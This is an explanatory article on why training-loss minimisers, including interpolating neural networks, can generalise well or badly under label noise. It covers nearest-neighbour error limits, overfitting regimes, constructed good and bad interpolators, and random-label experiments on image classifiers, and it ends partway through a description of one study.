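# Why global minimisers of the training loss can generalise badly

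## Training loss, test error and label noise

Supervised machine learning fits a function to examples, each of which pairs an input (such as an image or a row of measurements) with a label (such as an object's name or a price). A training algorithm searches a class of functions for one that reproduces the labels, usually by minimising the training loss, which is the average mismatch between predictions and labels on those examples. The user, however, wants accurate predictions on inputs outside the training set. For a long time the two aims coincided well enough that statisticians took a low training loss, within a suitably restricted class of functions, as good evidence of a good model. It is weaker evidence for large modern models, which can reach the lowest possible training loss in many ways, even when some of the labels are wrong. The resulting functions range from nearly optimal to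 useless on new inputs.

### Definitions

Suppose the training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) are independent draws from one distribution, and that future examples come from the same distribution. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) scores a single prediction. For numerical labels the usual choice is the squared loss, (f(x) − y)². For classes it is the classification error, which equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The empirical risk of a function f, another name for its training loss, is the average over the sample:

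R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The population risk is the expected loss on a new example:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Computing R(f) requires knowing the distribution, so in practice practitioners estimate it with the test error, the average loss on examples kept out of training. An empirical risk minimiser (ERM) is any function in the chosen class with the lowest R̂. Belkin (2021) points out in *Fit without fear* that infinitely many functions minimise the empirical risk unless one restricts the class.

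The Bayes risk R⋆ is the lowest population risk over all predictors. Under squared loss, the best predictor is the conditional mean f⋆(x) = E[y | x], and R⋆ is the average variance of the label around that mean. With two classes, the best predictor picks the more likely class, and R⋆ = E[min(η(x), 1 − η(x))], where η(x) is the probability that the label is 1 at input x. In both cases, R⋆ is positive when the input does not fully determine the label. The remaining variation in the label is label noise. The mathematics is the same whether this noise comes from careless annotation or from real randomness, as when two patients with identical test results have different outcomes.

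The excess risk is R(f) − R⋆, the avoidable part of the error. Under squared loss it equals E[(f(x) − f⋆(x))²], the mean squared distance from the best predictor. For two classes it is the probability that f disagrees with f⋆, with each disagreement weighted by |2η(x) − 1|, so disagreements add little where the two labels are almost equally likely.

A function interpolates if f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every training example, including the noisy ones. Its empirical risk is zero under either loss, which is the lowest possible value. So if a class contains an interpolator, its global minimisers are exactly its interpolators, and the training loss gives no basis for choosing among them.

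### The generalisation gap and the excess risk

The generalisation gap is the population risk minus the training loss, R(f) − R̂(f). People often read a large gap as a sign of a bad model. With noisy labels that reading fails, for a reason that takes one line. An interpolator has R̂(f) = 0, so its gap is R(f), and R(f) cannot fall below R⋆. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, draw the consequence that no bound on the gap of an interpolator can be sharper than the noise level, however much data there is. Put differently, for every interpolator

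gap = R⋆ + excess risk.

If a tenth of all labels are wrong at random, even the best possible interpolator has a gap of 0.10 between training and test error. The Bayes predictor f⋆ has a gap near zero on the same data, because it also disagrees with about a tenth of the training labels. Yet the two can be equally good on new examples. A small gap doesn't imply a low test error either. A classifier that always answers "cat" on a balanced set of cats and dogs has almost no gap and an error of one half.

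Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, gives a clean numerical case. The input consists of one informative feature with eight values and sixteen random bits that have no bearing on the label. The informative feature fixes the correct class, and noise then flips the label with probability 0.2 or 0.1, depending on the feature's value, for a Bayes risk of 0.15. Nikolaou trained five learners on 4,096 examples. All had the same training error, 0.001 (a few inputs should occur twice by chance with contradictory labels, which no function can fit). Their excess risks were far apart:

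| Learner | Training error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up table for training inputs, majority vote elsewhere | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Random forest (a vote among many randomised decision trees) | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting (a sum of small trees, each correcting the last) | 0.001 | 0.064 |
| One nearest neighbour | 0.001 | 0.125 |
| Single decision tree of full depth | 0.001 | 0.131 |

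The gap between training and test error is about 0.15 for the look-up table and about 0.28 for the single tree. Nearly all of the table's gap is the Bayes risk, which no method could have removed, but almost half of the tree's gap is error above the Bayes risk. Nikolaou built the look-up table for this demonstration, and nobody would deploy it, but the random forest is widely used and comes close to it.

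### One nearest neighbour with flipped labels

The nearest-neighbour rule in that table classifies an input by copying the label of the closest training input. For a training input, the closest point is the input itself, so if no inputs are repeated, the training error is exactly 0 whatever the labels are.

Now let a clean rule f⋆ assign each input its correct class, and let noise flip each label independently with probability p < 1/2, in the training data and in the test data alike. The Bayes risk is p. As the sample grows, the nearest training input moves arbitrarily close to the new one, and away from the boundary between the classes the two inputs have the same correct class. The copied label is therefore the correct class, flipped with probability p. The label of the test example is the same correct class, flipped independently with probability p. They disagree when exactly one of them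 has flipped:

R → p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

With p = 0.1, the limiting test error is 0.18 and the Bayes risk is 0.10, so the excess risk is 0.08. The generalisation gap is 0.18. More data will not bring the error below this limit, because even a very close nearest neighbour has a wrong label one time in ten. Nikolaou describes the prediction as behaving like a fresh noisy label, which a good predictor should avoid.

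Cover and Hart found the general form of this limit in 1967: the error of the rule tends to 2E[η(x)(1 − η(x))], which is at most 2R⋆(1 − R⋆) and so never more than twice the Bayes risk. They needed some continuity conditions. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gave a short proof for every distribution of inputs and labels. If x′ is the neighbour of x, the two labels disagree with probability

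η(x′)(1 − η(x)) + (1 − η(x′))η(x),

and this tends to 2η(x)(1 − η(x)) because η(x′) approaches η(x) on average, even for a discontinuous η. The upper bound follows from Jensen's inequality, the fact that the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. With randomly flipped labels the noise is the same everywhere, and the bound holds with equality.

The rule's error depends on the test labels, and 0.18 is its error on noisy ones. Measured against the correct classes, the rule errs exactly when the neighbour's label has flipped, so its error is p = 0.10, while that of f⋆ is 0. For noise of this kind, *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) divides the excess risk on noisy labels by 1 − 2p to get the excess risk on clean ones, which here gives 0.08/0.8 = 0.10. At p = 0.4 the excess risk on noisy labels is again 0.08, but the rule's error against the correct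 classes is 40%. Heavy noise in the test labels can therefore hide most of the harm done by noise in the training labels, and errors reported on clean test sets are not directly comparable with errors reported on noisy ones.

The standard fix is to take a majority vote among the k nearest neighbours. If k grows with the sample size, but much more slowly, the vote averages out the flipped labels. Belkin notes that training error and test error then both approach the Bayes risk. In the example with p = 0.1, voting gives training and test errors near 0.10. Copying one neighbour lowers the training error to 0 but raises the test error to 0.18.

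### Why minimising the training loss is sometimes safe

There is a good classical argument for empirical risk minimisation, and the conditions of the argument show where it stops. For a function fixed before the data arrive, the law of large numbers makes R̂(f) close to R(f). A trained model was not fixed beforehand. The algorithm selected it for its low training loss, and such a search tends to turn up functions whose loss is low on this sample by accident. The remedy is to ask for uniform convergence: with high probability, |R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ ε for all functions f in the class at once. Let f̂ be the empirical risk minimiser and g the function in the class with the lowest population risk. Then

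R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + ε ≤ R̂(g) + ε ≤ R(g) + 2ε

where the middle step holds because f̂ has the lowest training loss. So the minimiser is within 2ε of the best the class has to offer.

How large is ε? For classification error and a class of N functions, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n ).

With 1,000 functions, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.023, which is a useful guarantee. For infinite classes, a measure of capacity replaces the count N. The best known measure for two-class problems is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points on which the class can produce every possible labelling. The bound then shrinks roughly like √(capacity/n). For two-class problems, uniform convergence over all distributions holds exactly when the VC dimension is finite.

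A class that can fit any labels on n points contains at least 2ⁿ functions. With N = 2ⁿ, the formula gives an ε of at least √(ln 2 / 2) ≈ 0.59 for every n, which is larger than the error of random guessing. This applies to neural networks large enough to fit random labels.

Noisy labels leave very little room for a better measure of capacity to give a useful bound. Belkin considers a problem with two balanced classes and a deterministic clean rule, in which coin tosses replace a fraction q of the labels, so that R⋆ = q/2. A bound on the gap of an interpolator must be at least q/2 to be correct and below 1/2 to be useful. At q = 0.8, it would have to be between 0.4 and 0.5 without using any information about the noise level. Yet *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning* (2018) reports experiments in which the test error of interpolating kernel classifiers (weighted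 sums of similarities to the training points) stayed close to the Bayes risk even at very high levels of label noise.

Later theory made the difficulty precise in particular models. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) covers bounds that may depend on the trained model, the sample size and the confidence level. Under a mild condition, any valid bound of this type must sometimes stay above a constant while the true excess risk goes to zero. *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (2021) analyses linear fits on top of fixed random features. The excess risk again goes to zero while the classical bound becomes vacuous, but restricting uniform convergence to interpolators gives a bound that converges to a constant, which is loose but still usable.

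These results are consistent with the classical theorems. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the theorems' premises do not hold for such rich classes, and that a function can still predict well without a guarantee. But the fact that a function minimises the training loss is no longer by itself a reason to trust it. Something else has to select among the minimisers, whether the architecture, the training algorithm or an explicit preference for small parameters, and how well the selected function generalises depends on how well that preference suits the problem.

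### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort learning methods by what happens to their expected population risk as the number of examples grows and the distribution stays fixed. They define three regimes:

| Regime | Limit of the risk, squared loss | Limit of the risk, K balanced classes | Simple example |
|---|---|---|---|
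| Benign | R⋆ | R⋆ | Smoothing with a singular kernel |
| Tempered | Above R⋆ but finite | Above R⋆ but below 1 − 1/K | Piecewise-linear interpolation |
| Catastrophic | Infinity | 1 − 1/K, the error of random guessing | A polynomial through all n points |

The nearest-neighbour rule is tempered, since 0.18 lies between 0.10 and 0.50.

Singular-kernel smoothing predicts a weighted average of all the training labels, with weights 1/‖x − xᵢ‖ᵝ. The weight becomes infinite as x approaches a training input, so the curve passes through every label and the training error is zero whatever the value of β. Predictions elsewhere depend on β and the input dimension d, because the i-th nearest neighbour gets a weight roughly proportional to i^(−β/d). At β = d the weights run 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum grows without limit as data accumulate, so the nearest few labels, noisy or not, have a vanishing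 share of the total, and the noise survives only in very narrow spikes around the training points. Devroye and colleagues proved in 1998 that this choice is benign for classification. *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir, 2025) shows that overfitting is no longer benign when β differs from d. If β > d, a few neighbours dominate the sum and the overfitting is tempered, while if β < d, distant points get too much weight and the method fails catastrophically on some targets.

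For one-dimensional inputs, piecewise-linear interpolation joins neighbouring training points with straight segments, so each prediction lies between two neighbouring labels. Its error is therefore at most the noise in those labels plus the small change in f⋆ across the interval. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023) use this in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* to prove that the risk stays within a constant factor of the Bayes risk. For squared loss, the noise in the prediction at a fraction t of the way along a segment has variance σ²((1 − t)² + t²), where σ² is the variance of the label noise. This averages to (2/3)σ² over the segment, so the limiting risk is (5/3)σ², which is 5/3 times the Bayes risk of σ².

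A polynomial of degree n − 1 has n coefficients, and exactly one such polynomial passes through n points with distinct inputs, so the fit has no freedom left to limit the harm from label noise. The prediction at x is Σᵢ yᵢLᵢ(x), where Lᵢ is the polynomial equal to 1 at xᵢ and 0 at the other inputs, so the noise contributes a variance of σ² Σᵢ Lᵢ(x)². For evenly spaced inputs, the largest Lᵢ(x) grow exponentially with n near the ends of the interval, where small errors in the labels cause very large swings in the prediction between inputs. The problem comes from the exact match between the numbers of coefficients and examples, not from the use of polynomials. In a worked example in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), the test error of a polynomial fit peaks when the number of coefficients equals the number of samples, and falls again beyond that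 if the fit uses the smallest coefficients that match the data.

The boundaries between the regimes are partly a matter of convention. Barzilai and colleagues object to reserving "catastrophic" for classifiers no better than chance, because a function that is constant away from the training points can then pass as tempered. They call overfitting catastrophic whenever the error on clean labels stays above some positive constant however small the noise. A method that still misclassifies 30% of inputs as the noise shrinks towards zero would be tempered by the first definition and catastrophic by theirs. The regime can also depend on how error is measured. Joshi and colleagues studied the one-dimensional neural network with the smallest weights that fits the data, and found its overfitting tempered under absolute loss and catastrophic under squared loss. The difference comes from scattered tall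 spikes in the fitted function, which occur where two training inputs lie very close together but have different labels. When they placed the inputs on an even grid, the overfitting was tempered under both losses.

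## Two interpolators of the same data, one optimal and one as bad as possible

The methods compared so far fit different kinds of function, but even within a single class, minimisers of the training loss can generalise very differently. *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Interpolating Regime* (Mücke and Steinwart, 2019) shows this by construction, first for its own class of functions and then for a class of ordinary neural networks. In each class, two minimisers fit the same data perfectly, but as the amount of data grows, one tends to the best possible predictor and the other to its opposite.

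### One cell with ten labels

The construction starts from the histogram rule, which divides the input space into cells of equal size. For every input in a cell, it predicts the majority label of the training examples there, or their average if the labels are numbers. Among all functions that are constant on each cell, the histogram has the lowest training loss. It does not interpolate when a cell contains different labels, because a single prediction cannot match them all.

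When inputs lie on a line, a cell of width 0.1 might contain ten training examples, seven labelled + and three labelled −. The histogram predicts + throughout the cell and gets three training labels wrong. Changing the prediction to − inside a tiny box (on a line, a short interval) around each of the three negative inputs gives a function that fits all ten labels. Another function predicts − throughout the cell except in tiny boxes around the seven positive inputs, where it predicts +. It also fits all ten labels.

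Suppose that the true chance of + is 0.7 everywhere in the cell, that new inputs fall evenly across it, and that each box is 0.0001 wide. The boxes then cover 0.3% of the cell in the first version and 0.7% in the second. The test errors are

good version: 0.997 × 0.3 + 0.003 × 0.7 ≈ 0.301

bad version: 0.993 × 0.7 + 0.007 × 0.3 ≈ 0.697

As the boxes shrink, the two error rates tend to 0.3 and 0.7. The first is the Bayes risk. The second is higher than the 0.5 of a coin toss and is the highest error any classifier can have on such data.

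The 2021 revision of the paper uses squared loss, where the same cell works out a little differently. With labels +1 and −1 the average is 0.4, which matches none of the ten labels, so every training input needs a box. The good version predicts 0.4 outside the boxes and the bad version predicts −0.4. With vanishingly small boxes, the numbers are:

| Function | Training error | Test error | Training loss, squared | Test loss, squared |
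|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain histogram | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Good interpolator | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Bad interpolator | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.48 |

Under squared loss, the bad version isn't quite the worst possible, since predicting −1 outside the boxes would give a test loss of 2.8. The training loss would be the same, because once the boxes fit the labels, it doesn't depend on the prediction in the rest of the cell.

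Test errors between these two extremes are also possible. If the chance of + is 0.7 in every cell and a function uses the bad version in a fraction q of equally likely cells, its test error tends to 0.3 + 0.4q. So for every value from 0.3 to 0.7, some interpolator has a test error close to it.

### The theorem for histograms

Mücke and Steinwart work with inputs in the d-dimensional cube [−1, 1]ᵈ, labels in [−1, 1] and squared loss. Their functions, which they call inflated histograms, have the form

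f(x) = h(x) + Σᵢ bᵢ · 1[x is in the box around xᵢ],

where h is constant on each cell and bᵢ = yᵢ − h(xᵢ) is the correction that makes f fit the i-th label. (If an input occurs more than once, the average of its labels takes the place of yᵢ.) The good rule sets h to the ordinary histogram and the bad rule sets h to minus the ordinary histogram.

The corrections only work if every box lies inside one cell and no two boxes overlap. Making the boxes small prevents overlap, but an input could still lie almost on the border between two cells, so we shift the grid. Along each coordinate, we divide the width s of a cell into n + 1 equal strips and mark the position of each of the n inputs within its cell. The inputs occupy at most n strips, so at least one strip is empty, and we can place the border in the middle of it. Every input is then at least half a strip away from any border.

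The good rule works if the cell width s meets two conditions as n grows. First, s must tend to zero, or else each cell keeps averaging over inputs with different correct answers. Second, n·sᵈ, which is proportional to the average number of examples per cell, must tend to infinity, so that the label noise in each cell averages out. With ten examples in each cell and a 0.7 chance of +, the majority is − in about 5% of cells and there is a tie in another 10%. With a hundred examples, a wrong majority is very rare. If the cells were so narrow that most held a single example, the histogram would copy that example's noisy label, much like the nearest-neighbour rule.

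The total probability of the boxes must also tend to zero. For 10,000 inputs spread evenly over a square of side 2, boxes of half-width 0.0001 around them contain at most one in 10,000 new inputs. The boxes may shrink to single points, and then the theorem needs no assumption about the distribution of the inputs.

Under these conditions, the good rule is consistent by the theorem, meaning its risk tends to the Bayes risk. The bad rule tends to −f⋆, the Bayes predictor with its sign reversed, and its excess risk tends to 4E[f⋆(x)²]. In the cell above this is 4 × 0.4² = 0.64, the difference between 1.48 and 0.84. The exception is any input value with positive probability. It appears repeatedly in the training set, and an interpolator has to predict the average of its labels, so even the bad rule tends to f⋆ there.

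A second theorem gives the speed. Suppose that f⋆ is Hölder continuous with exponent α ≤ 1, so that its values at two inputs differ by at most a constant times their distance to the power α. Averaging over a cell then adds a squared error of order s²ᵅ, and the noise in the average adds one of order 1/(n·sᵈ). The two are equal at s = n^(−1/(2α+d)), which gives

excess risk of the good rule ≲ ln(n) · n^(−2α/(2α+d)).

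Up to the logarithmic factor, no method can achieve a better bound over all functions of this kind. The same bound holds for the squared distance between the bad rule and −f⋆, so the bad rule approaches −f⋆ as fast as the good rule approaches f⋆. Because h can be chosen freely, other interpolators of the same data learn at any slower polynomial rate.

### The same minima in neural networks

An inflated histogram looks artificial, but a fairly small neural network can imitate one. The networks here use rectified linear units (ReLUs), the standard building block whose output is σ(t) = max(0, t) for an input t. For a box with sides from aⱼ to bⱼ, consider

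B(x) = σ( 1 − (1/ε) Σⱼ [ σ(aⱼ + ε − xⱼ) + σ(xⱼ − bⱼ + ε) ] ).

Well inside the box, all the inner terms are zero and B(x) = 1. Outside the box, at least one inner term is ε or more, so B(x) = 0. In between, B falls from 1 to 0 over a ramp of width ε, because a ReLU network is continuous. The formula uses 2d units in the first hidden layer and one in the second.

A network that imitates an inflated histogram needs one such function for each cell and one for each training input. With at most n cells, it needs at most 2n functions, so 4dn units in the first hidden layer and 2n in the second are enough. To keep the number of cells, about (2/s)ᵈ, below n, the cell width must meet a third condition, s > 2n^(−1/d). The optimal width meets this condition once n is large enough. Mücke and Steinwart conclude that ReLU networks with two hidden layers of at least these widths have the same range of global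 minima as the inflated histograms: one consistent and nearly optimal, one tending to −f⋆, and many in between.

The 2021 revision adds a condition on the input distribution that no distribution can meet. The condition requires the highest probability of any box of half-width ρ to become negligible compared with ρᵈ, but about ρ⁻ᵈ such boxes cover the whole cube, so at least one must have a probability of roughly ρᵈ or more. For inputs with a bounded density, the conclusion holds without this condition, because the shifted grid already limits the half-width of the boxes to s/(3n + 3), and at that size the combined probability of the boxes and ramps tends to zero.

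*Generalization Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization on Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Nets* (Lin, Wang and Zhou, 2021) constructs a bad global minimum that needs no label noise. The network equals yᵢ in a tiny box around each xᵢ and zero everywhere else, so it fits clean labels perfectly but fails for any target function that is not close to zero. Such minima exist because the training loss does not constrain the function between the training inputs. Noise does change the shape of the good minimum. A smooth function can pass through all the clean labels, but a good interpolator of noisy labels has to leave f⋆ near the wrong ones and return to it quickly.

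The other extension concerns the good minima. Histograms don't achieve faster rates when the target is smoother than α = 1, because they are constant within each cell. Lin and colleagues instead start from a small network that cannot fit all the labels but whose error is guaranteed to be nearly optimal. They then build a larger network that agrees with it except in tiny boxes around the training inputs, where it takes the values of the labels. The larger network interpolates the data and keeps the guarantee up to a factor of 2, including the faster rates that smoother targets allow. This requires the depth to grow like the logarithm of n and the width of the first hidden layer in proportion to n.

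### Telling the two apart

Both networks have a training loss of zero, so proving that an algorithm reaches a global minimum does not establish how well the resulting network predicts. Such proofs exist for very wide networks, but Mücke and Steinwart call them useless as learning guarantees without information about which minimum the algorithm reaches.

The starting weights can completely determine which minimum training reaches. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. No direction lowers the loss at a global minimum, so a network that starts at the bad minimum stays there. Gradient descent also leads to the bad minimum from a region of starting weights around it.

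A low training loss is also not necessary for good prediction. The plain histogram has the same guarantees as the good interpolator, although its training loss in the cell above is 0.84 instead of 0. The histogram is not even a local minimum of the training loss in the network class, because adding a spike at a training input it gets wrong lowers the loss steadily as the spike grows from zero to full height. The test error hardly changes as the spike grows.

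The two interpolators are easy to tell apart on a validation set, a set of examples kept out of training. Outside the boxes their classifications are opposite, so exactly one is right on each new example. Out of 100 validation examples, the good one should get about 70 right and the bad one about 30. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the bad one does at least as well is below e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000.

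Mücke and Steinwart note that no statistically sound method can tell good interpolating networks from bad ones using the training set alone. In a sense, the training set does contain the evidence, because seven of the ten labels in the cell were + and the good rule is built on that majority. But using that evidence requires assuming that nearby inputs tend to have similar labels, and the training loss does not include that assumption.

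We can use a validation set only to choose among the available candidates. For the constructed networks, we can list a finite set of cell widths, and the candidate with the lowest validation error achieves the optimal rate even if α is unknown. For networks trained by gradient descent, theory does not yet guarantee that any candidate is good.

### Do trained networks end up in such minima?

The obvious objection is that nobody trains networks like these. Mücke and Steinwart themselves call their training procedure "useless for practical purposes". For a data set of 3,265 wines with 11 measurements each, the construction allows for 143,660 units in the first hidden layer and 6,530 in the second, with about 938 million connections between them, all but 143,660 of which have weight zero. There is no evident reason why training from random weights would produce such a pattern.

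Lin and colleagues looked for good and bad minima on these same data, in which tasters had scored white wines from 0 to 10. They used networks with four hidden layers of 2,000 units and trained them with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. Among several runs with different learning rates and starting weights, they found two whose training loss fell to zero but whose test errors were clearly different. So ordinary training can reach better and worse global minima of the same loss. However, the two test errors were of the same order of magnitude. The experiment also does not show how common bad minima are, because they picked the two runs to make the point.

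They also built the network with a spike at each training wine and zeros elsewhere, and compared it with standard methods. The errors below are root mean squared errors, in points on the tasters' scale:

| Method | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network, good run | 0.000 | 0.668 |
| Support vector regression | 0.628 | 0.696 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.668 | 0.706 |
| Linear ridge regression | 0.534 | 0.735 |
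| Constructed network with spikes | 0.000 | 5.931 |
| Kernel interpolation | 0.000 | 13.031 |

The constructed network's error of 5.931 is expected, because the network predicts 0 for almost any wine it has not seen and most of the wines have scores near 6. Training with Adam produced nothing nearly as bad, which supports the objection.

Kernel interpolation, in the last row of the table, generalised badly even though nobody designed it to. It fits a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves centred on the training inputs. Its error on the wines was more than twice that of the network built to be bad. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the small number of measurements per wine, which leaves many inputs close together and makes the equations for the weights numerically unstable. Kernel ridge regression, which uses wider curves of the same type and adds a small penalty on the size of the fitted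 function, had an error of 0.706.

Existence proofs also don't show how common each kind of minimum is. *How abundant are good interpolators?* (Chen and El Alaoui, 2026) proves that all but an exponentially small fraction of the linear classifiers that fit the data predict about equally well. Its numerical comparison indicates that, with many more parameters than examples, gradient descent finds a classifier that predicts better than the vast majority of them. Gradient descent from an ordinary random start thus seems more likely to reach good minima, at least in this simple model. But an unusual start can lead stochastic gradient descent to a much worse minimum, even in a standard image classifier.

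## Image classifiers trained first on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that ordinary training can fit labels unrelated to the inputs. Later experiments took networks that had fitted such labels and trained them on the correct ones. With plain gradient descent, these networks ended up classifying every training image correctly but did much worse on new images than networks trained in the usual way.

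### Fitting random labels

Zhang and colleagues used two standard collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR10 (50,000 small training images in ten classes) and ImageNet (about 1.28 million larger ones in 1,000 classes). In one copy of each collection, they replaced every label with a class drawn at random. They trained the same networks on both copies with the same settings, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. The table gives accuracies in per cent for runs without explicit regularisation, meaning no added measures against overfitting such as a penalty on large weights.

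| Network and data | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional), CIFAR10 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional), CIFAR10 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, CIFAR10 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

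Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks also reached zero training error on images made of random pixels. When a fraction of the CIFAR10 labels was random, the networks still reached zero training error, but their test error rose steadily with that fraction towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing.

If the test labels are random too, no function can predict them better than chance, so the Bayes risk is 0.90. A test error of 90% then means zero excess risk and doesn't indicate a bad minimiser. Results on the true labels are more informative about the choice of minimiser. All three CIFAR10 networks fit the true training labels perfectly, but their test accuracies range from 52% to 86%, so the architecture strongly affects how well the selected minimiser generalises.

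Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and only 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of dimension d. The construction projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, and places one ReLU just before each projected point. Each ReLU affects only the points after it, so we can choose the output weights in order along the line, each to fit the next label. For the CIFAR10 images, which had 2,352 numbers each after cropping, this takes 102,352 weights, while the small Inception network has 1,649,402.

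### What the experiment rules out

If a bound on the generalisation gap depends only on the architecture, the training method and the number of examples, it has the same value for true and random labels. The bound must be at least 0.90 to be correct for the random CIFAR10 labels, so it guarantees nothing better than guessing for the true labels.

This applies to uniform convergence over all functions the network can represent, which, as noted earlier, fails for any class that can fit all labellings. The Rademacher complexity, a common alternative to the VC dimension for two-class problems, makes the link to random labels explicit. It is

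E[ max over h of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢh(xᵢ) ],

where h takes the values +1 and −1 and the σᵢ are random signs. It reaches its maximum value of 1 if the class can fit all random labels. The argument also covers uniform stability, which measures how much a trained model can change when we replace one training example, because this too is a property of the algorithm and not of the labels.

The experiment does not show that large networks generalise badly, and it does not rule out generalisation bounds that depend on the labels or on the trained network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise limits the conclusion to bounds based on architecture alone and to simple uses of Rademacher complexity.

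Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a much older type of bound does distinguish the two cases. Before seeing the data, we give each function h in a countable class a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

If the weight halves with every extra bit needed to describe h, then functions with short descriptions get strong guarantees, however large the class is. A network that fits all 50,000 true labels and compresses to 1,000 bytes has a test error below about 24%, with 95% confidence. A network that fits random labels cannot get such a guarantee. There are 10ⁿ ways to label n images, so the functions that fit a typical random labelling have a total weight of only about 10⁻ⁿ. The square root is then at least about √(ln 10 / 2) ≈ 1.07, and because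 an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound correctly guarantees nothing.

Wilson cites a published bound of this general type that limits the CIFAR10 error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6%. The behaviour also occurs in Gaussian processes, a statistical method closely related to kernel regression. A Gaussian process fits CIFAR10 with partly random labels perfectly, and its test accuracy falls gradually as the share of random labels grows.

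### Restricting the bound to the networks that SGD finds

An obvious way to improve uniform convergence bounds is to exclude the networks that training never selects. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) takes this to its limit by keeping only the classifiers that the algorithm produces on typical training sets. It found cases where the bound still fails, even though all of these classifiers predict well.

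Their simplest case is a linear classifier trained on m examples. Each input has two parts. The first is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector with squared length 1/m. The second is Gaussian noise in D dimensions with variance 32/D in each, so its squared length is about 32. One step of gradient descent from zero gives the weights

w₁ = 2mu and w₂ = Σᵢ yᵢ · (noise of example i).

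For a new example, w₁ adds 4 to the correct side, and w₂ adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 32√(m/D). If D = 1,000m, this standard deviation is about 1, so errors are very rare. For a training example, w₂ adds about 32 to the correct side because it contains that example's own noise.

Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set S, while keeping the labels, gives a new set S′. In S′, w₂ contributes about −32 to each example and w₁ only 4, so the classifier trained on S gets every example in S′ wrong. S′ is exactly as likely a training set as S. A uniform bound may exclude a small fraction of training sets, but to exclude at least one set from every such pair, it would have to exclude half of all training sets. It must therefore cover some classifier that has a test error near 0 but an error of 1 on a training set it doesn't exclude, which makes the bound nearly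 1.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points, although its test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. They conjecture that SGD generally finds a function that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny fluctuations near the training points. The good interpolator built from a histogram and small boxes has the same form.

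Bounds that depend on the size of the trained weights can also grow with the number of training examples, m, even as the test error falls. For a five-layer network trained on images of handwritten digits with a batch size of 1, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), while two published bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

These results apply to two-sided bounds on |R(f) − R̂(f)|, the kind that existing techniques provide. They do not rule out useful bounds for networks trained with explicit regularisation. They also do not contradict the theorem that learnability requires uniform convergence, because that theorem is about whole learning problems. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence may still fail to explain why a particular algorithm generalises on a particular distribution.

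They are harder to reconcile with Wilson's position, because Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which extend the weighted bound above to distributions over functions, are also nearly vacuous in their examples. The difference seems to be which classifier the bound describes. In the linear example, deleting w₂ leaves a classifier with few parameters, a small test error and a useful bound, but that bound does not carry over to the original classifier. Bounds based on compression similarly apply to the compressed network.

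### Training on the true labels after random ones

A network that has fitted random labels gets about 90% of the true CIFAR10 labels wrong, so its weights are not yet a minimum of the loss on the true labels. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) examined where SGD ends up when it starts from such weights. To prepare the weights without using the true labels, they made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random subset of the pixels in each copy, and gave each copy its own random label. They trained the network until it fitted these labels or stopped improving, then switched to the original images with their true labels.

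They tested four common convolutional architectures (VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50 and DenseNet40) on four data sets:

| Data set | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR100 (100 classes) | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| CINIC10 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Restricted ImageNet, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels | about 123,000 | 4,800 |

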